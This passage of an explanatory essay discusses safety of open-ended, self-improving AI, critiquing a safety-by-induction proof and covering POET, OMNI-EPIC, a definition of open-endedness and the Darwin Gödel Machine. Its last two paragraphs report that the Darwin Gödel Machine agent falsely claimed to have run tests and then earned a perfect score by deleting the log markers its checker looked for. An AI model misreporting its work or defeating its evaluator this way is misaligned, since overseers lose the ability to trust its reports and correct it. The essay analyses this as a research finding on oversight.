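4. The system trains on the failures, including those found in real use. If it crosses a serious boundary, it stops and restarts from a version that has passed verification.

Sun and colleagues support the plan with a proof by induction. If the first system is safe, and every update to a safe system produces another safe system, then the system stays safe forever. The proof is valid, but it assumes that every update preserves safety, which is the difficult part. If each update had an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that 100 updates in a row would do so is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The design also allows people to redefine the safety margin after a serious failure, but the proof requires the set of safe systems to stay the same.

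In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman asked whether people can predictably control a system whose value lies in producing things they didn't expect, and described a tension between control and creativity. The obstacle-course program POET illustrates this tension, because its fixed set of obstacles kept the courses harmless but also limited their variety. OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system that Clune helped to develop, uses a language model to write new environments as code, which allows far more variety, but nobody can list in advance what it might produce.

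Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that a system is open-ended to an observer if its products keep surprising the observer but become more predictable as the observer studies them. Random static fails this test because there is nothing to learn from it. A stream of proofs that no mathematician could follow would also fail, at least from the mathematicians' point of view. A system that stayed open-ended to people would be easier to supervise because they could keep learning how it behaves. However, a product can be harmful even if people understand it, and they may learn too slowly to stop it.

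The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, provides a small practical test. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. The researchers ran it in an isolated environment with time limits. It sometimes claimed to have run software tests when it had not. The researchers asked it to fix this and scored its attempts with a program that checked its logs for certain markers. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the false claims undetected.

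The researchers caught this because they could inspect the archive and see which change had raised the score. Moving the scoring program out of the agent's reach would block this particular trick, but it wouldn't solve the problem of how to score an open-ended system over a longer period. A fixed test can't cover every new kind of behaviour. If the test changes along with the system, as R²AI's verifier would, it can eventually pass behaviour that the original designers would have rejected.
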